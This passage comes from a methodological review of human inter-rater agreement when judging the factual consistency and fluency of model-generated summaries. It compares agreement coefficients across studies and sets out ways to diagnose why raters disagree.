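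The two very low values for correctness are harder to interpret because they come from comparisons that examined parts of the new system, where the answers may have differed little in accuracy. Raters would then have had few clear differences to agree on, although they still agreed fairly well on fluency.

*Don't Say What You Don't Know* (King, Shen and colleagues, 2022) also studied BART, with and without a method for avoiding unsupported statements. Three expert raters scored consistency and fluency from 1 to 5 on 30 summaries from each of two datasets. King and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which shows how closely two raters' rankings of the same items match. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, and it does not fall when one rater scores every item lower by the same amount.

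For one-sentence summaries of BBC articles from the XSum dataset, the average tau between pairs of raters was 0.60 for consistency and 0.84 for fluency. Exact agreement was 66% for consistency and 89% for fluency. Fluency averaged between 4.6 and 4.8 in the wider evaluation of the same systems, so the high tau suggests that the raters mostly agreed on which few summaries read less well. The raters also agreed more often about which system had written the more fluent summary (82%) than about which had written the more consistent one (69%).

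### No gap, or the opposite one

The same raters produced a different result on King and colleagues' other dataset, where the systems described scientific concepts using papers as sources. Tau was 0.55 for consistency and 0.43 for fluency, but exact agreement was still higher for fluency, at 69% compared with 55%. As in *SEAHORSE*, raters gave the same rating more often on readability but were no better at telling the items apart.

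Relevance in this dataset is an extreme example. The raters matched on 93% of the descriptions, but tau was only 0.20, which King and colleagues attribute to the low variance of the scores. Low variance may also have lowered tau for fluency. With 30 descriptions, though, a difference of 0.12 could easily be sampling error. The result is evidence against a general rule that raters agree less on consistency, but weaker evidence that they agree less on fluency.

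A larger study also found higher agreement on consistency than on fluency. In *Revisiting Automatic Question Summarization Evaluation in the Biomedical Domain*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had two raters with biomedical backgrounds score summaries of 500 questions from patients. Each question had one reference summary and four summaries generated by models from the BART generation. On a scale from 1 to 5, Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for consistency, 0.68 for fluency and 0.57 for relevance. A third person then revised the scores, which raised all three kappas but didn't change their order.

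Fluency scores were again near the top of the scale, averaging 4.7 to 4.8, while consistency averaged 3.1 to 3.3. Because of this difference, kappa could rank agreement on the two in the opposite order from exact agreement. Suppose kappa was unweighted and the raters gave fluency only 4s and 5s, averaging 4.7. They would match by chance on 58% of the summaries, and a kappa of 0.68 would mean that they matched on about 87%. If they used all five points equally often for consistency, a kappa of 0.75 would mean that they matched on only 80%.

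*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), one of the best-known studies of summary evaluation, also fails to support the common report, but for a different reason. It collected ratings of summaries of 100 news articles, generated by 16 models from 2017 to 2019. Three experts and five crowdsourced raters scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A summary was consistent if it contained only statements that the article entailed, and fluency was the quality of individual sentences.

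Fabbri and colleagues reported one alpha for each group of raters, using squared differences. Alpha was 0.49 for the crowd and 0.41 for the experts, and the experts' alpha rose to 0.71 after they rechecked their larger disagreements. To compare the four qualities, Fabbri and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the raters' scores for each summary. The experts disagreed most on relevance and coherence, and agreed well on consistency and fluency.

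The standard deviation of each summary's ratings does not correct for chance agreement, and nearly all these summaries were consistent. Of the 17 model entries with published averages, 12 scored above 4.8 for consistency. Some models only copied sentences from the article, so they had little chance to introduce errors. Fluency was also high, with only three averages below 4.5. Coherence averages ranged from 2.28 to 4.18, which left more room for disagreement. The experts' low spread on consistency therefore shows that they seldom gave very different scores, but not that they could reliably identify unfaithful summaries.

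The crowdsourced raters showed no clear difference between the qualities. Fabbri and colleagues suspected that an overall impression had influenced every score. One summary was factually correct but repeated the word "camera" three times in a row. The experts gave it an average of 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd gave it 3.2 and 2.8. The correlation between the two groups' average scores for each summary was close to zero. Similar agreement on two qualities can mean that raters judge both equally well, or that they barely distinguish between them.

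### Ratings of newer models

All the models in these studies are several generations old. Work from 2025 and 2026 gives little support to a general gap.

In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), large language models summarized product reviews together with information such as product descriptions. Raters scored the summaries in two rounds, and overall alpha rose from 0.70 to 0.86. In both rounds, raters agreed most on faithfulness and on coverage of the product's features. They agreed less at first on coherence, among other qualities, while agreement on fluency was stable. The paper attributes the high agreement on faithfulness to product information that raters could verify.

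In *TRIDENT and SHAKTI*, Agrahari, Kumar and Singh (2026) had four native Hindi speakers rate 800 texts for fluency on a three-point scale and factuality on a five-point scale. The texts came from a collection that includes human writing and the output of eight model families, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The factuality rating covered whether the content was accurate and relevant, not whether a source supported it.

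| Quality | Scale | Krippendorff's alpha | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Three points | 0.769 | 0.719 |
| Factuality | Five points | 0.776 | 0.543 |
| Coherence | Yes or no | 0.535 | 0.456 |
| Written by a person or a model | Two options | 0.671 | 0.543 |

Fluency and factuality have equal alphas, but fluency has a much higher Fleiss's kappa. If alpha gave credit for near misses and Fleiss's kappa did not, that could explain a difference on a five-point scale, but not in the last two rows, which have only two possible answers. In those rows, alpha and Fleiss's kappa should be almost identical if all four people rated all 800 texts, because both pool the raters' scores. The published values differ by 0.08 and 0.13. The coefficients may come from different subsets of the ratings, or one set may contain an error, so neither column is good evidence about the gap in agreement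 between fluency and factuality.

Agreement can also be too low on every quality for a difference between qualities to show. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts rated analyses of financial reports by Claude, DeepSeek, GPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Ordinal alpha was close to zero, and sometimes negative, for all five qualities, including factual accuracy. Because alpha was calculated separately for each system, differences between systems could not raise it. A high alpha required the experts to agree on which of a single system's answers were better.

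Other recent results show that raters do not always agree easily on readability. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) collected ratings of text in several languages on four qualities and measured agreement with an index that compares the variance among raters with the largest possible variance. For summaries, the index was 0.68 for clarity and higher for the other three qualities. The index does not penalize a restricted range, so the lower value for clarity means that raters' scores were further apart. Raters do not always agree with themselves, either. In the drug discovery study by Granqvist and colleagues, experts who scored five questions twice gave the same score 82% of the time on average, with a weighted kappa of 0.69.

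Braun (2025), in *ReproHum #0031-01*, repeated a 2022 evaluation of readability alone. The items were questions and answers about children's stories, some written by people and some generated by two systems that predate ChatGPT. Five language-processing researchers rated them in 2024 on a scale from 1 to 5, with two raters for each question-answer pair. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.41. The original paper had reported values of 0.73 to 0.79, but another team recalculated alpha from the original data and got 0.43.

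The new raters were stricter and used more of the scale. For the main system, the average fell from 4.71 to 3.85 and the standard deviation rose from 0.70 to 1.35. A wider spread normally raises alpha if the raters' errors stay the same size, but alpha hardly changed, so the disagreements must have grown too. The alpha for readability, about 0.4, is lower than several consistency coefficients from other studies, although they can't be compared directly because the tasks and coefficients differ.

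Some recent papers report a single agreement figure for several qualities, so they can't show whether raters agree less on consistency than on readability. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.71 for three raters across factual reliability, credibility and readability. Readability averaged about 4.3, and factual reliability averaged 3.72 before the system corrected the summaries and 4.08 afterwards. If the calculation pooled all three qualities, the difference between their averages would have raised kappa.

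### When both qualities are near the top of the scale

When generated text is fluent and errors are rare, scores for both consistency and readability can fall in a narrow range. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied answers that Gemma 4 wrote from articles in the Danish national encyclopedia. A model judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and relevance. For the questions that the system answered, the average across the two qualities was between 4.29 and 4.41 with each of five search methods for finding articles. If human raters scored such answers as highly, they would see few unfaithful ones, so a low kappa would be weak evidence of whether they could recognize unfaithful answers.

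*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) shows the effect in human ratings of one aspect of the quality of medical conversations. Two groups of people gave identical scores in 97.05% of cases, but Cohen's kappa was −0.01, which implies chance agreement of 97.1%. Scores for whether a model followed the relevant guideline had a kappa of 0.81. Judging this involves comparing an answer with a document, much like judging factual consistency, so such comparisons do not necessarily produce low agreement.

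A calculation shows how far rarer errors alone could lower kappa. Suppose two raters independently decide whether a summary contains an unsupported statement. Each correctly flags 80% of the summaries that contain one and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| Summaries with an unsupported statement | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 88% | 0.46 |
| 2% | 90% | 0.18 |

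The raters are equally careful in every row. As the model improves, they agree more often but kappa falls, because false alarms make up a growing share of the summaries they mark as flawed. A gap in kappa between consistency and readability may therefore shrink or reverse with the next generation of models, depending on which quality improves first.

Few studies of current models report quadratic-weighted kappa separately for each quality, partly because researchers distrust it when scores are this high. *From Judgments to Issues* reports Cohen's kappa in an appendix and calls kappa unstable when most items receive the same rating. Its main results are exact agreement, which ranged from 64% to 100% on 28 legal issues, and Gwet's AC2, which was at least 0.93 on every scale. However, even random ratings can produce AC2 values that high. The scales covered legal matters, such as how generally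 the model had stated an issue, and do not correspond directly to consistency and readability.

### Comparing the studies

The table below lists the studies that published a separate coefficient for each quality.

| Study | Raters and scale | Measure | Consistency or correctness | Readability or fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SEAHORSE*, 2023 | Trained raters, yes or no | Pairwise agreement | 0.73 | 0.89 (grammar) |
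| *SEAHORSE*, 2023 | Trained raters, yes or no | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.47 | 0.35 (grammar) |
| *CiteBench*, 2022 | Three raters, 1 to 5 | Quadratic kappa | 0.18 to 0.42 | About 0.50 |
| Su and colleagues, 2022 | Three per answer, preference | Fleiss's kappa | 0.06 to 0.47 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| King and colleagues, 2022, news | Three experts, 1 to 5 | Kendall's tau | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| King and colleagues, 2022, science | Three experts, 1 to 5 | Kendall's tau | 0.55 | 0.43 |
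| Yuan and colleagues, 2023 | Two raters, 1 to 5 | Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Agrahari and colleagues, 2026 | Four raters, 1 to 5 and three points | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Agrahari and colleagues, 2026 | Four raters, 1 to 5 and three points | Fleiss's kappa | 0.54 | 0.72 |

Only values in the same row are comparable, so averaging the columns would be meaningless. A tau of 0.60 does not indicate better agreement than a quadratic kappa of 0.42, because differences in raters' strictness lower quadratic kappa but not tau. Even within a row, the comparison can be unfair if one quality has a longer scale or a much narrower range of scores.

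The common finding that raters agree less on consistency than on readability holds best for raw agreement, which indicates how often a second rater would change a score. *SEAHORSE* and King and colleagues both reported raw agreement for the two qualities, and raters matched less often on consistency in all six languages and both datasets. *SummEval* is a partial exception, since its experts gave similar consistency scores when nearly every summary was faithful.

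After correction for chance, raters agree less on consistency than on readability in some tasks but not in others. The best evidence comes from long answers that raters had to check against the web, where chance agreement was about the same for both qualities. This was not the case for summaries of patients' questions, which averaged 78 words, or for product summaries with facts that raters could easily verify. Short or easily checked sources may explain these exceptions, but the descriptions of scientific concepts do not fit that explanation.

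The evidence for current models is too limited to show whether raters generally agree less on consistency than on readability. Among the 2025 and 2026 studies, only the Hindi ratings have a clearly lower coefficient for factuality than for fluency, and that gap disappears when agreement is measured with alpha.

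## Why raters disagree about consistency

Two raters may give the same summary different scores for factual consistency because they define consistency differently, because one of them is stricter, or because one of them missed an error. The summary or its source may also have two reasonable readings. These causes need different remedies, but any of them can produce the same kappa.

Suppose rater A scores eight summaries 5, 4, 4, 3, 5, 4, 4 and 3. The table shows three sets of scores that rater B might give them:

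| B's scores | Exact agreement | A's mean minus B's mean | Pearson correlation | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 3 3 2 4 3 3 2 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 5 3 3 4 4 4 4 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 4 4 3 5 4 4 3 | 88% | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

In the top row, B ranks the summaries exactly as A does but is one point stricter. In the middle row, the raters are equally strict but differ by one point on half of the summaries. In the bottom row, they differ only on the first summary, which A scores 5 and B scores 3.

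Researchers can see the difference in strictness from the means and the correlation, but they can't tell from any statistic why one summary got both a 5 and a 3. B may have noticed an invented date that A overlooked, marked the summary down for an omission, or understood a vague sentence differently. To find out, researchers have to ask the raters or have someone check the text again.

### Different definitions

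When raters have to explain their labels, the explanations sometimes show that they were judging something other than consistency. *TOFUEVAL* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) studied summaries that GPT-3.5-Turbo and four smaller open models wrote of interviews and city council meetings. Professional raters marked each sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the transcript, and wrote a short explanation for each "inconsistent" label. Two raters labelled some of the material, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.42 for the interviews and 0.34 for the meetings. The kappa was unweighted because there were only two labels.

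The instructions defined a consistent sentence as one that the transcript states or implies, and all the raters had attended a practice session. But their explanations showed that they had marked sentences inconsistent because the summary was incomplete or the sentence did not address the requested topic. The form may have encouraged the first mistake, because a different group of raters judged completeness and a rater who noticed an omission had nowhere else to record it. That cannot explain the second mistake, because the same raters also scored relevance.

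Tang and colleagues then reviewed the explanations and removed labels that did not fit the definition. This review could only correct cases where a rater had wrongly marked a sentence inconsistent. Raters who missed an error wrote no explanation, so this evidence probably makes definitions look more important, relative to missed errors, than they were.

Instructions may need to be very specific to prevent such differences. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) had two raters check claims by GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and two other models, some against patient records. They warned the raters that a claim can be medically correct and still be "not stated" in the record, and asked them not to fill gaps from their own knowledge. Under their instructions, a claim that correctly describes something as absent, such as that a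 note does not mention diabetes, counts as supported. Without that rule, a rater who found no supporting passage might reasonably choose "not stated".

### Different strictness

Kappa can fall close to zero when one rater scores much higher than the other. *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (Wallace, Saha and colleagues, 2020) tested five versions of BART on summarizing clinical trials. Two doctors scored how far each summary agreed with the conclusions of a published review of the same trials, on a scale from 1 to 5. One was Iain Marshall, who co-wrote the paper, and the other was a freelancer. Their linearly weighted kappa was 0.535 on 50 pilot summaries but 0.04 on a later random sample from ten other reviews, where Marshall's scores were on average 1.62 points higher than the freelancer's.

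Linear kappa can be close to zero even if the raters rank the summaries in the same order. Suppose Marshall's lowest score were at least as high as the freelancer's highest. The average distance between their scores would then equal the gap between their means for both real and random pairs, so linear kappa would be exactly 0, whatever the correlation. This is an extreme case, as the doctors' scores probably overlapped, but it shows that they could have shared some judgement despite a kappa of 0.04.

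Wallace and colleagues report that the two doctors' scores ranked the systems in broadly the same order. For example, both doctors gave a higher average to a version of BART whose source texts had the key findings marked than to the same model without marking. The freelancer's averages were 3.46 with marking and 2.92 without, and Marshall's were 3.70 and 3.35.

This is only modest evidence of agreement. Marshall's averages include the pilot summaries, on which the doctors agreed much more, and the difference between his two averages was not statistically significant. Raters can also agree about which system is better on average without agreeing about individual summaries. A correlation for the later sample alone would have been more informative.

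The fall from 0.535 may also be exaggerated. Wallace and colleagues tried three freelancers on the pilot summaries and kept the one whose scores agreed with Marshall's. The best agreement score among several candidates on a small sample tends to overstate how well that candidate will agree later.

Raters disagreed most often when the published review found no reliable evidence for a treatment but suggested a possible benefit, and the generated summary reported only the lack of evidence. The instructions did not specify how much to subtract for leaving out the possible benefit. If such summaries were common, a rater who always forgave the omission would look generally lenient. The gap between two raters' means can therefore reflect how they score this one type of summary, not only how strict they are overall.

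Differences in strictness can split more than two raters into groups. In *JUDGEBERT*, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) asked five law students to score from 1 to 10 how well GPT-4-turbo had preserved the legal meaning of 297 passages from French-language insurance forms. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.10. Three students had similar score distributions, with many 10s, while the other two resembled each other and gave more 1s. Beauchemin and colleagues attribute the low alpha to regular disagreement between the two groups.

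The scoring procedure probably widened the gap. Students first decided whether a simplification was accurate, imprecise or clearly wrong, which set a starting score of 10, 6 or 1. They then subtracted a point for each error. Two students who found the same single error could give a 9 and a 5 if one had first judged the simplification accurate and the other imprecise.

The groups do not prove that D and E shared an interpretation, because two raters can have identical score distributions and still disagree about most individual items. Legal knowledge may also have affected the ratings, since Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that it let students infer context and case law that the model did not have.

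### Missed errors

Raters can miss many errors in summaries they label "consistent". In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) re-examined news summaries from DeFacto, a 2023 dataset, including 500 that the original raters had labelled consistent. A language model, prompted to suggest too many errors rather than too few, listed possible errors, and the researchers judged each one. They confirmed inconsistencies in 128 of the 500.

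Judging from their published counts, they discarded another 88 of the 500 because they could not decide whether a suggested error was real. Only 284, or 57%, remained as clearly consistent. When two of the researchers independently judged the same 150 examples, they agreed on 88%, with a kappa of 0.73. They were therefore fairly reliable, though both considered suggestions from the same model.

Some of the 128 errors may not have been oversights. Peisakhovsky and colleagues count a true detail as an error if the source does not contain it, and the original raters may have seen such details and accepted them. When the researchers later tested four models on finding errors, the models most often missed true but unsupported details. The models also often flagged omissions as inconsistencies, even though their instructions were to check only facts in the summary. The raters in Tang's study made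 the same mistake.

Raters may also overlook errors more easily when they give one label to a whole summary. Most benchmarks treat a summary as unfaithful if any sentence in it is unsupported. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether human labels follow this rule. They had five open models label each sentence, then took the minimum and the mean of each summary's labels. The minimum follows the rule, because one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary fail, while the mean gives credit for supported sentences. Human labels correlated better with the mean for all five models in one benchmark, and for three of the five in each of two others, where most of the differences were small.

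Zhang and colleagues then looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. A reviewer checked 51 such sentences from the three benchmarks and found that 37 were unfaithful. The rate was higher on a fourth benchmark, HaluEval, but *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatGPT as the source of HaluEval's labels. If that is correct, the HaluEval result is not evidence about human raters.

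A rater who accepts a summary with one factually inconsistent sentence may have missed the error, or may have noticed it but used a definition of consistency that allows it. A single label for the whole summary cannot distinguish these two cases.

### Whether explanations sway adjudicators

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check summaries from SummEval and a similar dataset, QAGS-C. Two of the researchers then adjudicated conflicts between the human labels and the models, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and 100 of the 242 in SummEval. The two agreed on 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases before discussing the rest.

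The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Who disagreed with the human label | Adjudicators sided with the model or models, QAGS-C | Adjudicators sided with the model or models, SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 15 of 21 | 55 of 63 |
| Gemini alone | 6 of 8 | 20 of 27 |
| GPT alone | 1 of 12 | 3 of 10 |

The adjudicators could see the human label, each model's written reason and any passage a model had marked as unsupported. The original raters had left no comparable explanations for their labels. A fluent explanation from a model might therefore have persuaded an adjudicator that a harmless paraphrase was an error. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons and marked passages may have influenced the decisions. The adjudicators also applied their own definitions of hallucination, so some reversals may reflect a change of definition rather than an error the original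 raters missed.

The adjudicators often rejected GPT's verdicts, but this does not necessarily mean they were hard to persuade. In 19 of the 22 cases where GPT alone disagreed with the human label, GPT had found no error and Gemini had marked one. Gemini's explanation supported the human label, so the adjudicators did not have to resist a one-sided argument to reject GPT's verdict.

Whether the models found an error mattered more. When at least one model found an error in a summary that people had labelled consistent, the adjudicators sided with the model in 72 of 78 cases. When a model found no error in a summary that people had labelled inconsistent, they sided with the model in only 28 of 63. This would happen if people often overlook errors but rarely invent them, or if adjudicators find a marked passage more persuasive than an assurance that nothing is wrong.

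Two findings suggest that persuasion is not the whole explanation. When both models agreed that a summary contained no error, the adjudicators still kept the human label of "inconsistent" in 13 of 40 cases. In the review by Zhang and colleagues, the models gave only a yes-or-no label for each sentence, so no explanation could have swayed the reviewer, who still confirmed about 73% of the flagged sentences as unfaithful. However, the reviewer may have expected to find errors in sentences selected this way.

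Raters therefore do miss real errors, but probably less often than the adjudicators' decisions suggest. A fairer test would include convincing arguments for errors that do not exist and count how often the adjudicators accept those arguments.

### Ambiguity in the source or the claim

Some disagreements remain even when raters are careful and use the same definition. The clearest evidence comes from research on natural language inference, in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another, much as raters of factual consistency do.

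*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) found that disagreements about inference often persist as researchers collect more ratings and vary the amount of context. The study used 50 raters, and a later paper, *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), describes the disagreements as reproducible. If people disagreed only because their attention lapsed, most would still choose the same answer, so stable splits suggest that they understand the sentences differently.

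Raters also notice different inferences. In *X-PARADE* (2023), raters compared pairs of paragraphs and marked which information in one was new and which they could infer from the other. Some inferred a detail that others marked as new. A rater can therefore miss support for a claim as well as an error.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four raters label 500 sentence pairs and explain every label, to separate mistakes from reasonable differences. At least a month later, the same raters judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, without being told who had written it. They rejected 11% of their own explanations.

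| Labels included | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| All original labels | 0.35 |
| Labels that the original rater still accepted | 0.50 |
| Labels that most of the other raters accepted | 0.69 |

Even after the strictest filter, the pairs had an average of 1.28 acceptable labels each. Much of the original disagreement was therefore error, but some was not. These proportions do not apply to ordinary text, because the researchers chose sentence pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed. Removing labels that other raters reject is also likely to raise alpha. The raters read each other's explanations before judging their own, so a persuasive argument may have changed some of their minds.

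Ambiguity is common in generated summaries too. For *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), linguists re-examined 770 sentences from the council meeting summaries in TofuEval. They judged 131 (17%) ambiguous, meaning that the sentence was faithful on one plausible reading and unfaithful on another. In one of the paper's examples, from another dataset, a summary refers to "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The source supports this if it means Brexit itself and his comments on climate change, but not if it means that he commented on both.

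Ambiguity alone probably can't explain the kappa of 0.34 for the meeting summaries. If two raters agreed on every clear sentence and chose at random on the ambiguous 17%, they would disagree on about 8.5% of all sentences. In the final version of TofuEval, roughly 18% of the sentences from these summaries are labelled inconsistent. For raters who use the label that often, a kappa of 0.34 means disagreement on about 19% of sentences, so ambiguity would account for a little under half of the disagreement. Its share would be smaller if the raters used the label more often before Tang and colleagues removed the false alarms.

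Koupaee and colleagues removed the ambiguous sentences and found that models then agreed better with the human labels. They did not test whether human raters also agreed better with one another, though that seems likely.

Ding and colleagues found far fewer sentences with two readings, but many that needed outside knowledge to verify. They labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-8B and several older models. About 15% were unfaithful, fewer than 1% were linguistically ambiguous, and 9% needed outside knowledge. For example, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986, and the summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A rater who knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket sees direct support for the claim, while a careful rater who doesn't know this sees none.

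The two estimates of ambiguity differ partly because the studies define it differently. Koupaee and colleagues include implicit inferences and small shifts in meaning, such as calling a converted trawler a fishing boat. Ding and colleagues have separate categories for sentences with implicit support and sentences that require outside knowledge, so far fewer cases count as ambiguous. A rule about outside knowledge could settle many of these cases, although raters would still differ in what they know.

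These uncertain cases matter more as models improve. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, but 16% either needed outside knowledge or could be read two ways, so a rater would see more than twice as many debatable sentences as clear errors.

### How to find the cause

A single round of scores contains too little information to separate these causes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, explain why with a simple model of a rating:

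rating = μ + β + ρ + σ

Here μ is the item's true value, β is an error the item causes in every rater, ρ is the rater's lasting tendency, and σ is the error on one occasion. Strictness is part of ρ, and a lapse of attention is part of σ. In this version of the model, β is the same for every rater, so it makes ratings wrong without making raters disagree. Chew and colleagues also describe a version in which each rater has a separate true value for each item, which allows for different interpretations. With only one rating from each person, a lapse looks the same as a considered difference of opinion.

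Researchers therefore need several kinds of evidence. The table lists what each pattern suggests and what else could produce it:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The means differ, the correlation is high, and the gap is similar for all kinds of summary | Different strictness | The higher-scoring rater notices fewer errors |
| Raters form stable groups | Different definitions | Different strictness or knowledge of the subject |
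| Reasons mention omissions, style or relevance | Different definitions | The form has no other place to record these faults |
| A rater changes a score in a blind second round | Missed error | A random choice on an ambiguous sentence |
| Both raters keep their scores after reading each other's reasons | Ambiguity | Different definitions |
| Raters overlook planted errors | Missed errors | They noticed the errors but thought them trivial |

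It is easiest to start with the existing scores. Besides the means and the correlation, researchers can examine the table of paired scores used to compute kappa. If B is simply stricter, B's score is lower in nearly all the disagreements. A few large disagreements suggest missed errors, ambiguous sentences or a rule that only one rater applies. Many small disagreements in both directions suggest that the raters cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring points on the scale.

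With at least four or five raters, researchers can look for groups by calculating the correlation and the difference in means for each pair. They cannot detect groups with only two raters. In the insurance study, six of the ten pairs of students combine one of A, B and C with one of D and E. If D and E correlated well with A, B and C but scored lower, the groups would differ mainly in strictness. If each group agreed internally but the two groups ranked the simplifications differently, the students would probably be applying different definitions, and the average score would describe neither group's view.

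Researchers should next ask raters for reasons and marked passages on the items where they disagree. Raters who gave a high score should provide these too, because otherwise researchers learn nothing about the errors those raters missed. Each rater can mark the doubtful words in the summary and the source passage that supports or contradicts them. If A and B mark the same source passage but reach different verdicts, they disagree about its meaning or about the rule. If only B marked the passage, A probably missed it.

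After several weeks, raters should then rescore some items, including ones they had agreed on, without seeing their earlier scores or anyone else's reasons. If A now gives the lower score that B gave originally, A's first score was probably a lapse. If A keeps the original score, researchers can show both raters the reasons and ask them to score the item again. The reasons should come after the blind rescoring because a rater who changes a score only after reading an argument may have recognized a mistake or may simply have given way.

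Researchers can check raters' scores against a known answer by planting errors in the summaries. In the summary of the library article, they could change the £600,000 repair bill to £800,000 and see who notices. Suppose two raters each catch 80% of such errors independently. Out of 20 planted errors, both would catch about 13, only one would catch about six, and both would miss about one. The raters would disagree about those six even though they use the same definition of consistency. Researchers can also find the errors that both raters miss, which they can't do with an agreement coefficient.

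However, detection rates for planted errors are probably too optimistic, since Weber-Genzel and colleagues cite evidence that artificial labelling errors are easier to spot than real ones. It helps to plant details that fit the text and to include pairs of true and false additions. Peisakhovsky and colleagues did this with one model, GPT-4o. They took true but unsupported details that the model had missed and replaced them with similar false ones. GPT-4o detected 88% of the false versions, which suggests that it had accepted the true ones because of its own knowledge. If human raters showed the same difference, they would be checking claims against what they know instead of against the source.

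The test set should also include accurate summaries that leave something out. If the instructions say to ignore omissions, a rater who marks these summaries as inconsistent has misunderstood the definition of consistency.

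## Stricter definitions, smaller units and other ways of answering

Researchers can try to reduce disagreement about factual consistency by writing a rule for each kind of doubtful case, asking about one clause at a time, or having raters choose between summaries instead of scoring them. Some of these changes also raise agreement coefficients without making the raters' judgements more alike.

### Rules for doubtful cases

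Suppose raters A and B agree about everything except true details that the article does not contain. A treats such a detail as a clear fault and gives the summary a 3, while B ignores it and gives a 5. The last two of these ten summaries each contain one:

| Summary | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
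| Rater B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Quadratic kappa is 0.69, which shows that the raters need a written rule on such details. A rule that they are faults and a rule that they are harmless would each raise kappa to 1, so kappa can't be used to choose between the two rules.

In *ICLE++* (Li and Ng, 2024), pairs of raters scored 1,006 persuasive essays by university students learning English. They used written rubrics to score ten traits from 1 to 4 in half-point steps, but still interpreted two of the traits differently. For thesis clarity, they disagreed about whether an essay with a clear but implicit thesis deserved a high score. For prompt adherence, some gave a high score to an essay that addressed only one part of a two-part prompt, while others required both parts. The raters then agreed that a clear implicit thesis should score highly and that an essay must address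 the whole prompt.

| Trait | Same score | More than half a point apart | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis clarity | 45% | 21% | 0.69 |
| Prompt adherence | 49% | 19% | 0.67 |
| Development of ideas | 57% | 9% | 0.67 |
| Sentence structure | 58% | 7% | 0.69 |

Large disagreements were about twice as common on the two ambiguous traits as on the others, but kappa was no lower. The essays differed more in thesis clarity than in, for example, development. The variance of the final scores was twice as large, which offset the effect of the extra disagreement on kappa.

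Li and Ng did not measure agreement again after settling the rules. By a rough calculation, kappa would have risen from 0.69 to about 0.8 if the rule for thesis clarity had cut the large disagreements to 9% and each of these had been one point wide.

*Autorubric* (2026) has a similar gap in its rules. A second set of labels for 50 items had a kappa of 0.62 with the reference labels for factual accuracy, and most of the disagreements were about whether an omission counts as a factual gap. One sentence in the guidelines could settle that. The reference labels were assigned when the synthetic test items were written, so the kappa does not measure agreement between two ordinary raters.

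A rule helps only if raters can apply it. Ding and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark, FaithBench, for its "Questionable" category, which is for cases where the label may depend on whom you ask. To use it, a rater has to guess what other people would say. In one case, two of four raters chose "Questionable" and one chose "Benign" for a sentence that Ding and colleagues consider fabricated.

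Ding and colleagues' alternative is a decision tree, in which raters answer questions such as whether the sentence states a fact and whether the document supports it. The rating tool rejects a final label that conflicts with these answers, and raters who rely on outside knowledge must cite a web page. These checks should prevent some careless mistakes, but Ding and colleagues published no agreement figure, so their effect is unknown.

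Adding categories can also create new disagreements. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers, kappa between experts and reviewers was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a factual error, 0.86 for the broad type of error and 0.80 for the specific type. The reviewers were checking the experts' labels, which probably raised all three values. Researchers who only need to know whether a statement has support may therefore do better with a few clear rules than with a detailed list of error types.

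### An example for each score

Even with a shared definition, raters can disagree about where one score ends and the next begins. In the essay study, 31% to 40% of the essays received trait scores exactly half a point apart. When an essay fell just short of a 3, some raters gave it a 3 because that was the nearest score, and others gave it a 2.5 because it had not reached the standard for a 3. The raters eventually agreed to use the nearest score, and said that more scored examples and a description of every half-point would help.

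For the library summary, researchers could attach an example to each score:

| Score | Example |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every statement follows from the article, even if the summary leaves out the shorter opening hours |
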